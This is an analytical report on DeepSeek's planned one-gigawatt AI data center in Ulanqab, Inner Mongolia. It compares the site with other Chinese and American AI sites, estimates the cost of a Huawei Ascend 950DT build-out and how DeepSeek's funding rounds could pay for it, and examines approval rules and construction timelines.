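The figures for VNET and Huawei are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. Envision's 2 GW and Z.ai's 1 GW may include cooling.

Envision's campus is the most obvious challenge to Bloomberg's statement. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company designed it for one million petaflops and up to one million accelerators. Global Times reported that it began operating on 6 August. But the campus is probably running at a small fraction of its planned capacity, because one million accelerators would be two-thirds of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei has many other customers. Envision could settle the question by publishing how many chips it has installed or how much power they use.

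The planned figures also suggest that Envision had a chip like the 950DT in mind. One petaflop per accelerator is almost exactly the 950DT's 8-bit speed, and 2 GW for a million chips allows 2 kilowatts each, which is about right for a 950DT with networking and cooling. If the petaflops are 8-bit, the full campus would have about 505,000 H100e. Colossus 2 already has more than twice as much on less than half the power, so Envision's campus would not be the world's largest by computing speed.

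In July, Z.ai, the Chinese AI company also known as Zhipu, was building a one-gigawatt project with only Chinese chips, according to 凤凰网. In September, Outlook Business reported that Z.ai had completed a data center for Chinese-made processors, but did not give its size or the number of chips in operation. That data center may be the gigawatt project, its first phase or a different site, so it is too early to count a full gigawatt as running.

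DeepSeek's planned gigawatt is about 4.5 times the current IT power of VNET's campus, but only 1.4 times the 700 MW that the campus should reach in 2027. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e for the campus, assuming that the new buildings also get 910Cs. That assumption is questionable because Epoch AI also expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory for the 910C in 2026. If the additional 479 MW went to 950DTs instead, VNET's campus would have about 254,000 H100e, and DeepSeek's full gigawatt would have at most slightly more. If VNET does get the 910Cs, DeepSeek would have considerably less computing than VNET.

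Epoch AI expects another building to bring Huawei's smaller Horinger site to 216 MW and 104,000 H100e in late December 2026. After that, the Ascend 950 building would increase the site's power by 63% but its computing by only 36%. To allow for empty racks, Epoch AI multiplies each Horinger building's capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate in the area. It describes no such reduction for VNET. At 64% occupancy, the rate that local authorities report for Ulanqab as a whole, VNET's campus would have about 79,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

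Bloomberg's statement is probably still true of computing equipment that is already running, but it is no longer safe to repeat without checking Envision and Z.ai. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, so a larger Chinese site could also be missing from it. By early 2028, DeepSeek's first batch alone would not stand out among the biggest Chinese sites.

### The largest American sites

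American companies already run sites of about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 MW of IT power, and lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, despite having less power than New Carlisle.

Five American sites should each exceed 1.5 GW by the end of 2028. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW. At one gigawatt, DeepSeek's site would be large in 2028 but well behind the largest sites, even in power.

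The difference in computing would be greater. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues from Colossus 2's level in November 2026, the largest site will have about 4.6 million H100e in early 2028. DeepSeek's full gigawatt of 950DTs would provide 6% as much computing, and the first 160,000 chips would provide less than 2%.

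Google's data center in Omaha shows how much a site can gain from better chips. It has 237 MW of IT power, only slightly more than VNET's campus, but 199,000 H100e of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that it will reach 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in 2028, which is more than four times the computing on two-thirds more power. DeepSeek could also replace its chips over time, but it would depend on Huawei to make better ones.

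### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China could make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many, because its energy is practically free. Huang has a commercial reason to say that export controls don't work, but the argument has some merit. Many AI tasks can run on a larger number of slower chips, and Ulanqab has room for sites that use a lot of electricity. According to Antena 3, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNN that China is trying to exploit its ability to build energy infrastructure quickly, while the United States struggles to generate enough power and connect new sites. Most of Ulanqab's Bayin data center park was built in two years.

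ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* argues that China's AI chips are worse than American ones and that there are fewer of them. To match the largest American clusters, Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American lab does, which is difficult because so many of them are competing for the same supply.

The numbers for Colossus 2 mostly support ChinaTalk. Matching its current 1.16 million H100e would take about 4.2 GW of 950DTs. Ulanqab could conceivably supply that much power, since companies there have already committed to about 15 GW. But matching Colossus 2 would also take at least 2.3 million chips, or about seven years of 950DT production at Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The actual wait would be shorter because Huawei plans to produce more and better chips, but cheap electricity would not shorten it. Fast construction is also not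 unique to China. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centers, most of which are American, go from empty land to operation in less than two years.

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China ahead in energy but the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. They nevertheless rate the two sides' AI models as equal. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing for AI training as China, but that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes the small gap partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

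A shortage of computing may hurt DeepSeek more from now on. Remote access to foreign servers provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing before the United States banned it in November, and smuggled chips provided another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance probably have enough Nvidia chips in stock to help them through the next year, while smaller companies such as DeepSeek have smaller reserves. The power in Ulanqab is mainly valuable to DeepSeek because it lets the company run whatever chips it can get, including inefficient ones. That power would be a larger advantage if Huawei's chip production grew quickly enough to fill the data center.

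## What a gigawatt costs and how DeepSeek could pay

Nobody has reported a price for the Ulanqab site. With Huawei chips and Chinese builders, a gigawatt of IT power would probably cost between $23 billion and $38 billion. If the gigawatt covers the whole site, including cooling, the range is $19 billion to $30 billion. DeepSeek raised about $23 billion in 2026, which is plenty for a first phase but probably not enough for the full gigawatt.

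### Published estimates

Jensen Huang told an audience in Berlin in October 2026 that each gigawatt data center costs $50 billion. That includes land, the building shell, power, cooling, computing equipment, networking and storage, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. In June he had given a range of $50–60 billion and predicted $80–100 billion soon, as El Financiero's *¿Cuánto cuesta construir una 'fábrica de IA'?* (2026) reported. About a week later he put a site in South Korea at about $60 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *Nvidia's Huang pegs Korean AI buildout at potential $360b*. 陳 cited the $50 billion figure alongside DeepSeek's project, but that price is for a site full of chips DeepSeek cannot legally import.

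The research firm Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $35 billion, according to Euro2day's *Berstein*. GPUs made up 39% of this, networking 13%, ordinary processors 3%, and mechanical and electrical systems almost a third. Bernstein thought Nvidia had probably based its higher figure on later, more expensive generations of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus in Ulanqab cost $8.4 billion for 221 MW of IT power, or $38 billion per gigawatt. The estimate doesn't reflect local prices, because Epoch AI uses the same rate for every site, whatever its chips or country. The figure includes $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works.

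VNET's campus probably cost much less. Epoch AI's estimate of the campus's computing capacity implies about 162,000 Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* prices Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which has 384 of these chips, at about $8 million, so the hardware would have cost about $3.4 billion. Buildings at Chinese prices would bring the total to just under $5 billion.

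### Cheaper buildings, expensive chips

ChinaTalk puts construction costs at $5.5–6.5 million per megawatt in China, compared with $8–12 million in the United States. A survey by the consultancy Turner & Townsend found a cost of $6.12 per watt in Shanghai, or $6.12 billion per gigawatt (Ngo, 2025, *Singapore ranked world’s 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*). This is about half of Epoch AI's allowance, which also covers land and utility works. Land and labor should cost less in Ulanqab than in Shanghai.

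The survey covers ordinary air-cooled data centers. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025) found that liquid-cooled AI sites in the United States cost 7–10% more. Electrical equipment accounts for 48% of their construction budget, mechanical equipment (mostly cooling) for 33%, and the shell for 9%.

The price of Huawei's chips could cancel out what DeepSeek saves on buildings. In September Huawei raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. The main reason was the high cost of memory, which Chinese chipmakers often buy through grey-market channels at several times the normal price. Bloomberg reported a 60% increase, which implies an earlier price of about 156,000 yuan. Its sources also said Huawei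 had set the new price with reference to Nvidia's B200, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为据报将上调最先进AI晶片零售单价多达60%*.

This reverses ChinaTalk's conclusion that a data center's computing systems would cost less in China than in the United States. In its model of a 400 MW data center, CloudMatrix systems in China cost $4.2 billion and Nvidia systems in the United States cost $5.6 billion. The same power would run about 200,000 950DTs, which would cost $7.5 billion at the September price, not including servers or networking.

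The table gives two cases for a gigawatt of IT power filled with 562,000 950DTs. The lower case uses the chip's price before the increase and assumes that other computing equipment costs about $7,400 per chip, which is what remains of CloudMatrix's price after subtracting the cards at early-2026 prices. The higher case uses the September price and adds 50% for other equipment, close to the proportion in both CloudMatrix and Bernstein's breakdown. For construction, both cases apply Turner & Townsend's American proportions to the Shanghai price, and the higher case adds a 10% premium for liquid cooling.

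| Part of the cost | Lower case | Higher case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950DT cards | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Other server parts, networking and storage | $4.2 billion | $10.5 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $2.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Cooling and other mechanical equipment | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Building shell, site costs and contractors' fees | $1.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
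| Total | $23.4 billion | $38.1 billion |

These totals leave out land, substations and any wind or solar farms DeepSeek might have to finance. The higher total matches Epoch AI's $38 billion only by coincidence, since it includes much cheaper buildings and more expensive hardware than Epoch AI's figure. Electricity would cost about 3 billion yuan ($0.5 billion) a year, which is small by comparison.

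The price of the cards is the largest uncertainty. DeepSeek might get a discount for a very large order, or might have agreed on a price before the summer increase. Neither price report specifies whether 250,000 yuan is the price of the version with 144 GB of memory per chip that Huawei first announced or the 96 GB version it now lists for its 950DT cabinet.

On the same assumptions, the first 160,000 chips and 285 MW of buildings to house them would cost $6.7–10.9 billion, or 45–73 billion yuan.

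### The two funding rounds

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The other investors included NetEase, JD.com and China's national AI fund. Reuters' figure of $7.4 billion is for the same round, which valued the company at more than $50 billion.

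A larger second funding round appeared in company registers in November. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership in Hangzhou, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Tencent and three CATL-backed funds are the largest, each with about 9.6% of the partnership. China Mobile and an arm of CITIC Securities have about 7.7% each, and the investment firm Monolith has 7.2%. World Journal reported that state-owned investors supplied more than a fifth of the money, which would be at least 20 billion yuan.

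Reports differ on the funding total. Bloomberg's sources said about 100 billion yuan, World Journal gives 105.5 billion, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives nearly $16 billion, the dollar equivalent of 105.5 billion yuan. The register does not record the sum, but if Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, China Mobile 8 billion and Monolith 7.5 billion, their percentage shares all imply a total of 104.5 billion. Investors tend to commit round sums, so the total is probably closer to 105.5 billion than to 100 billion.

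The two published valuations differ for the same reason. Dividing 100 billion yuan by the 17.3% stake gives about 579 billion yuan, or the $86 billion that Bloomberg reported. Using 105.5 billion yuan gives about 611 billion yuan, close to the 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) that Yicai Global reported.

The investors have little say over how DeepSeek spends the money. In June they had to invest through a partnership that Liang runs, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Only the state AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Most outside investors in the second round also have no votes. Liang could therefore commit billions to Ulanqab without their approval.

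Some investors could also be suppliers. China Mobile already has a data center in Ulanqab and might lease space to DeepSeek, and CATL makes the large batteries the site would need. No report has connected either investment to such a deal.

### What the money would cover

The two rounds together raised 151–156.5 billion yuan, or $22.5–23.3 billion. The first 160,000 chips and their buildings would cost between 30% and 50% of this. The full gigawatt would cost 157–256 billion yuan, so even the low estimate would use up everything DeepSeek raised.

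DeepSeek intended the second round to pay for model training and recruitment as well as computing infrastructure, according to a Shanghai Securities News report in Global Times, which described computing as the main priority. Neither report breaks down the spending or gives a budget for Ulanqab. An analyst quoted in the coverage expects most leading Chinese models to grow to 5–8 trillion parameters next year, compared with about 2 trillion for DeepSeek's today, and spending on computing could rise several times over. Much of that spending would go to training, which DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to do on the Huawei chips.

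Staff will also cost more. In June DeepSeek said it would at least double the size of every department. It has also lost people to ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026). If DeepSeek spent half of the money on Ulanqab, it could pay for roughly 300 to 490 MW. That would be a large site by Chinese standards, but DeepSeek would need new funding or a lot of revenue to build the full gigawatt. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

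### Owning and leasing

DeepSeek reportedly plans to lease some capacity as well as build its own, which could mean renting data halls or renting computing with the chips already installed. When a company rents a hall, the landlord pays for the building, electrical equipment and cooling. The tenant buys the chips and usually pays for all the power it has reserved, even if it uses less. VNET's campus may work this way, since Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own the chips there.

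Renting halls for the whole gigawatt would save DeepSeek $6.1–6.7 billion upfront, which is only 18–26% of the total. Renting half and building the rest would save about $3 billion, and in either case chips would remain the largest expense.

The effect on annual costs is smaller still. In a model of a one-gigawatt American site, Epoch AI calculates annual costs by multiplying the purchase price of servers and networking by 0.24 and that of buildings by 0.13. These factors spread the price over the equipment's life and add a return on the capital. They give $4.2–7.5 billion a year for computing equipment and $0.8–0.9 billion for buildings in the two Ulanqab cases. A landlord would have to charge at least the annual building cost to make a profit, so DeepSeek's main reasons to rent would be to keep its cash and start sooner.

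The lifespan of the chips matters far more. Epoch AI's American site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A company that owns 950DTs bears the risk that Huawei's next chips make them obsolete.

DeepSeek could pass on some of that risk by renting ready-to-use computing capacity from a supplier that also buys the chips. It would pay little upfront, but the supplier would want a multi-year contract priced to cover the chips' loss of value. Renting for several years can also cost more than buying, which is why DeepSeek's engineers defended owning their 2021 cluster. Renting makes most sense if DeepSeek needs capacity before its own site is ready, or if a supplier has Huawei chips that DeepSeek cannot get.

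### Loans and a share sale

No source mentions a loan for the site, but lending against AI chips is growing in Asia. The borrower usually repays such a loan from sales of computing and pledges its customer contracts and chips as collateral, according to 高 in *8.2万亿美元AI盛宴背后，银行业悄然涌入亚洲GPU融资赛道*. Lenders therefore focus mainly on how reliable the customer is and how long its contract lasts. A landlord in Ulanqab could borrow against a long lease with DeepSeek, which would bring in bank money without DeepSeek itself borrowing.

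Lenders worry about "rapid depreciation, technology obsolescence and volatile rental rates", according to a finance lawyer quoted in Chuang and Liu's *Banks chase risky chip loans*. Nvidia reduced that worry in two recent deals by agreeing to buy any computing capacity the borrower could not sell. There is no public sign that Huawei makes similar promises.

In November, banks paused billions of dollars in loans for data centers that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent after the United States tightened its chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*. Those deals depend on access to American chips in Southeast Asia. A site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips would not need American licences, but international banks might still avoid DeepSeek. Chinese banks are more likely lenders, and DeepSeek's state-owned shareholders should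 make them easier to approach.

DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market, according to Business Standard. DeepSeek wanted to begin the process in 2026 but had not decided how much to raise. According to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026), CITIC was conducting due diligence in September, but the two companies had not yet signed a formal agreement for pre-application tutoring. Bloomberg expects that DeepSeek could list in 2027.

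If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company at November's valuation, it would raise about 68 billion yuan ($10 billion). The listing and the year's fundraising would then total about $33 billion, which is within the cost range for a full gigawatt. However, Liang also wants to use the listing's proceeds to keep staff, and a fall in AI shares before the listing would reduce those proceeds.

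### If demand or prices fall

Each 950DT in the first batch would need to earn about 7 to 12 yuan an hour, around the clock, to cover its share of the equipment, buildings and electricity. According to DeepSeek's own data, one chip brings in 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, about ten times the higher figure. At that rate, a 250,000-yuan card would earn back its price in 88 days.

That is an upper limit, because chips sit partly idle at night and DeepSeek's free chatbot users pay nothing. At 118 yuan an hour, a gigawatt of 950DTs would earn about $87 billion a year, more than twice the $40 billion that Huang claims for a gigawatt site. The revenue also has to pay for research and staff.

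Prices will probably fall before the site is full, and DeepSeek is one of the companies pushing them down. It made a 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent earlier in 2026, and it expects to cut the model's price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in large numbers, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). If prices fell 75% from the level used to calculate the 118 yuan and paying customers used half of the capacity, each chip would earn about 15 yuan an hour. The first batch would still cover its costs but leave little to pay for the rest of the gigawatt.

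DeepSeek can limit this risk by building in stages and ordering chips for each hall only when it has enough users to need them. Leases are harder to adjust because the rent continues even if demand drops or the chips arrive late.

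## Approval, construction and the 2027–2028 date

DeepSeek can probably have some computing running in Ulanqab by early 2028, the later end of the target Bloomberg's sources gave, but doing so in its own building would be difficult. If construction went at the pace of VNET's first building in the city, builders would have to start clearing land by late December 2026, and there is no public sign that they have started. The full gigawatt would most likely take until 2029 or later.

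### Land, filing and the energy review

A company building a data center in China first files the project with the local authorities. It then needs land, planning and construction permits, an environmental assessment, fire-safety checks and an energy review, according to Mondaq's *云上方圆（四）*. Filing is easier than seeking approval because officials mostly record the project rather than decide whether to allow it. Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶* describes the energy review as the decisive step, and says a company using a data center only for its own business generally doesn't need the telecom licence required of a company that rents one out.

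Under Inner Mongolia's *固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法* (2025), a company cannot begin construction until the authorities have approved how much energy the project will use and how efficiently. The regional government reviews projects that use at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year. Projects in "key sectors" that use 500,000 tonnes or more go to the NDRC in Beijing. A site drawing one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 billion kWh, equivalent to about 1.08 million tonnes of coal, which is more than twice the threshold for NDRC review.

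The first 160,000 chips would probably exceed the threshold too. With cooling, they would use the equivalent of about 390,000 tonnes by one conversion and more than twice that by the other, which counts the fuel a power station burns to make the electricity. The rules use the higher result. They also forbid splitting a site into smaller applications, so DeepSeek could not avoid the threshold that way.

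The NDRC decides which industries count as key sectors, and Inner Mongolia's rules do not list them. According to The Star, BloombergNEF found that large data centers now need national approval before construction. This suggests that data centers are a key sector, but BloombergNEF could have meant a separate restriction. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* described rumors that the NDRC and the industry ministry had circulated guidance limiting what local governments may build.

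The deadlines for a regional review add up to between four and a half and six and a half weeks, not counting the time a company spends correcting its report. Officials have three working days to check the documents, outside experts have seven to evaluate them, and officials then have 12 to decide, or 22 in a complicated case. A national review probably takes longer, because the city and the region must examine the project before they send it to Beijing, and these deadlines do not apply to the NDRC.

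Ulanqab also seems to meet a national requirement on rack use. Under the 2024 plan *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a city should not normally plan new large data centers if less than half of the racks are in use at its existing ones that have been open for at least a year. Ulanqab's reported rate is 64%, although that covers all racks, including new ones.

An approval would not prove that DeepSeek was building, because a company has two years to start construction before its approval expires. Cleared land would not prove that the project had been approved, either. Shaanxi's 2025 version of the energy-review rules does not count leveling a site, laying temporary roads or connecting water and power as the start of construction. Inner Mongolia's version has no such definition, but both versions apply the same national regulation.

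### What can happen at the same time

DeepSeek could therefore probably prepare the site, design the buildings and order equipment while officials review the project. It could order chips even earlier. Once the foundations are in, one team can put up the shell while another builds the substation and power lines. Crews can also install cooling equipment before a building is finished. In February 2025, for example, VNET's first five buildings in Ulanqab had their chillers in place but no complete roofs.

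The last steps are harder to overlap within a single hall. Electricians install the transformers, batteries and cables, and engineers then test the power and cooling, often using heaters in place of servers. After that, technicians install the chips and check that they work together. But one hall can go through these steps while the next is still a shell. Inner Mongolia's rules also let the authorities inspect a project in phases, so the first hall would not have to wait for the rest of the data center.

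New designs could shorten the electrical work. At Envision's campus in Ulanqab, researchers from SemiAnalysis saw a 5 MW hall where a type of transformer converts 10,000-volt current directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. This removes several pieces of equipment that builders would otherwise have to buy and connect, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. But the hall is a small pilot, and DeepSeek has not said what design it would use.

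The shell usually takes longest of the on-site steps, but the grid connection can take even longer. According to BloombergNEF, grid equipment in some parts of China takes longer to build than the data center it serves. Ulanqab has plenty of electricity, but DeepSeek would still need substations to receive it. Huawei's site at Horinger has a 304 MW substation, and a one-gigawatt site would need more than three times that capacity.

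A direct line from a wind or solar farm would require another approval. By the end of September 2026, authorities across China had approved only 12 such lines for computing sites, according to 央广网's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). DeepSeek could open the data center sooner if it first used grid power and bought green certificates, and added a direct line later.

### VNET's buildings, seen from above

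VNET's campus is the best comparison for judging the schedule, because it is in the same city and Epoch AI has followed it since builders began clearing the land.

| Date | Stage | IT power running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | Land clearing begins for buildings 1 and 2 | None |
| April 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete | None |
| July 2025 | Building 1 opens | 38 MW |
| November 2025 | Buildings 2 and 5 open | 171 MW |
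| December 2025 | Building 4 opens | 221 MW |
| September 2027 (projected) | All nine buildings in the main section open | 700 MW |

The first building took about 15 months from land clearing to operation. Building 2 opened 19 months after clearing began, and the first 221 MW took 20 months. Epoch AI's figure of roughly a year for each eastern building is therefore too low for the first two.

The opening dates are partly guesses, because satellite images show bare ground, roofs and chillers but not the electrical work indoors. Epoch AI assumes that each building opens three months after its structure is complete. If the first building needed six months, it opened in October 2025, 18 months after clearing began. Images can also miss the start of work, because satellites don't take a usable picture every day. In its analysis of construction speeds, Epoch AI warns that images and permits can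 lag behind events.

Cooling fans sometimes provide better evidence. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan can leave colored traces in the image. Epoch AI's *satellite explorer* cites such traces as evidence that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating in August 2026. Spinning fans suggest equipment is producing heat, though they could also be running as part of a test.

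VNET's western buildings have been slower. Builders cleared the land in late 2024, but the structures were still incomplete in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects about two years from clearing to opening, which may hold for building 9, since it lacked only its roof in May and could open by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI also expects the nine-building section to be fully open only in late 2027 or early 2028, about three years after clearing.

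The images don't show the reason for the delay. VNET may have been waiting for chips, power or tenants, or it may have had too few workers for so many buildings at once. Building 3's final roof was under construction at the same time as building 4's, but Epoch AI did not list building 3 as operational in 2026, so a building can apparently look almost finished long before it adds any computing capacity.

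### Why Caixin's figures are shorter

According to the AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's article, conventional data centers take 6 to 12 months to build in China, 12 to 24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. The summary also mentions a modular data center in Ulanqab that takes 100 days to deliver. Factories build and equip the sections of a modular data center, so workers on the site mainly connect them.

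These figures cover less of the process than Epoch AI's. VNET's first building took 12 to 13 months from land clearing to a complete structure, which is close to the top of Caixin's range. The other two to three months in Epoch AI's total are for fitting out the building. Neither Caixin's range nor Epoch AI's total includes the time a company needs to get approvals before construction.

The 100 days probably begin once the site has its permits, foundations and power supply, and the factory may have started on the modules before then. The figure is also for one modular data center rather than a gigawatt campus. It appears alongside the views of Wang, the Alibaba Cloud manager, who argues for exporting modular data centers and so has a reason to quote the best result. China Unicom's estimate of at least six months per phase in Ulanqab, which Epoch AI cites, is a safer minimum.

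Envision's campus shows that it is possible to build faster than VNET. Envision built its first 120 MW in less than a year and plans to have 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027. But Envision makes much of its own power equipment, and DeepSeek has never built a data center on this scale.

### When DeepSeek would have to start

When Bloomberg published its story in July, 17 months remained until the end of 2027, or 20 if "early 2028" extends to the end of March. The table counts back from both dates. Its modular case assumes that the ground and power supply are already prepared.

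| Pace | Latest start to open by 31 December 2027 | Latest start to open by 31 March 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VNET's western buildings, about 24 months | December 2025 | March 2026 |
| VNET's first building, about 15 months | Late September 2026 | Late December 2026 |
| Envision's first phase, up to 12 months | End of December 2026 | End of March 2027 |
| Modular building, 100 days | Late September 2027 | Late December 2027 |

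To open a conventional building in 2027 at the pace of VNET's first one, DeepSeek would have to start by early December 2026. If it started slightly later, it could still open one in early 2028, but winter is a bad time to start in Ulanqab because the ground freezes and fresh concrete needs protection from the cold. If DeepSeek waited until late March 2027, the same time of year VNET started in 2024, it would have to build as fast as Envision did to open by the end of March 2028.

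The first opening could be quite small and still meet the target. VNET's first building has 38 MW, about 4% of a gigawatt. A building that size would hold about 21,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, or 13% of the 160,000 DeepSeek reportedly wants. Housing all 160,000 would take 285 MW, more than VNET opened in its first 20 months.

The same thing seems to have happened at Z.ai's site. In July 2026 etnet relayed a Bloomberg report that Z.ai had built a data center designed for one gigawatt of power and had begun using part of it. Z.ai has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but the report gave neither the number of clusters nor the computing power in use. A headline in early 2028 that DeepSeek's gigawatt site had opened could likewise mean that only one hall was operating.

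The full gigawatt would take much longer. Epoch AI projects that VNET will add an average of 17 MW a month from land clearing to 700 MW. If DeepSeek began in January 2027 and built at that rate, it would reach 794 MW of IT power in late 2030 and 1,000 MW in late 2031. Envision plans to build faster, reaching 800 MW in at most about 29 months. At that pace, DeepSeek would reach 794 MW in spring 2029. However, Envision would have to add 40 MW a month from its August opening, about four times the rate of its first phase if that took nearly a year. DeepSeek could hire more builders, but it would still need enough chips to fill the halls.

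### Leased halls and possible delays

Leasing would make the date much easier to meet. If DeepSeek rented a finished hall, the landlord would already have the land, the approvals and a grid connection. DeepSeek would need a few months to install and test its chips, so it could begin as late as September 2027. VNET's building 9 might be available, unless ByteDance or another tenant has already reserved it. Envision is building for two internet companies that Tom's Hardware does not name, and no published source identifies DeepSeek as one of them.

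It is unclear whether a rented hall would count toward the target. Lenta.ru's and 陳's summaries both apply the date to part of the new data center, which suggests that the target refers to DeepSeek's own site. DeepSeek probably already has some machines in rented rooms in Ulanqab, so if any computing in the city counted, DeepSeek might have met the target before Bloomberg reported it.

Chips are the most likely cause of delay. By December 2026, some of Huawei's recent customers had to wait until the second half of 2027. DeepSeek could accept that wait if Huawei then delivered on time, but a few more months would leave it with a finished hall and no chips to put in it. Switching to another chip could also cause delays, because Inner Mongolia's rules require a company to apply again if its main energy-using equipment changes.

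The grid is a smaller risk for the first hall than for the full site. A few dozen megawatts might fit on an existing substation, but a gigawatt would not. DeepSeek would also compete with more than a dozen other companies for equipment and workers. Across Inner Mongolia, projects already in operation make up only 7.46% of the 731.1 billion yuan of planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Many of the other projects are new, so the low share does not mean they will fail, but most still have to get through the same steps.

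### Signs of a start

Nobody had published a photograph, an address or a construction permit for DeepSeek's site by early December 2026. In August, The Energy Mag described the construction schedule as unclear. In September, a Bloomberg article in The Star named DeepSeek and Z.ai among companies "erecting" data centers of a gigawatt or more in the region. The reporter had seen cranes and building frames in Ulanqab but did not connect any of them to DeepSeek. "Erecting" is therefore weak evidence that work on DeepSeek's site had begun, especially since Kiến Thức still described the campus as planned in November.

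Data Center Map lists the site's stage as "Announced" from July and credits DeepSeek with the announcement, but DeepSeek never made one.

Political support seems secure. When Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab's high-tech zone in October, he called for later construction there to go ahead on schedule, HK01 reported. Local officials are therefore less likely to refuse DeepSeek's project, although Xi did not mention it and the NDRC could still limit its size.

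The public should be able to find any approval on the online platform Inner Mongolia uses for energy reviews, though it could be listed under a subsidiary or a landlord. The lack of an identified construction site is stronger evidence of a late start than a missing approval record would be, but satellite images might not show who owns a newly cleared field among so many others.
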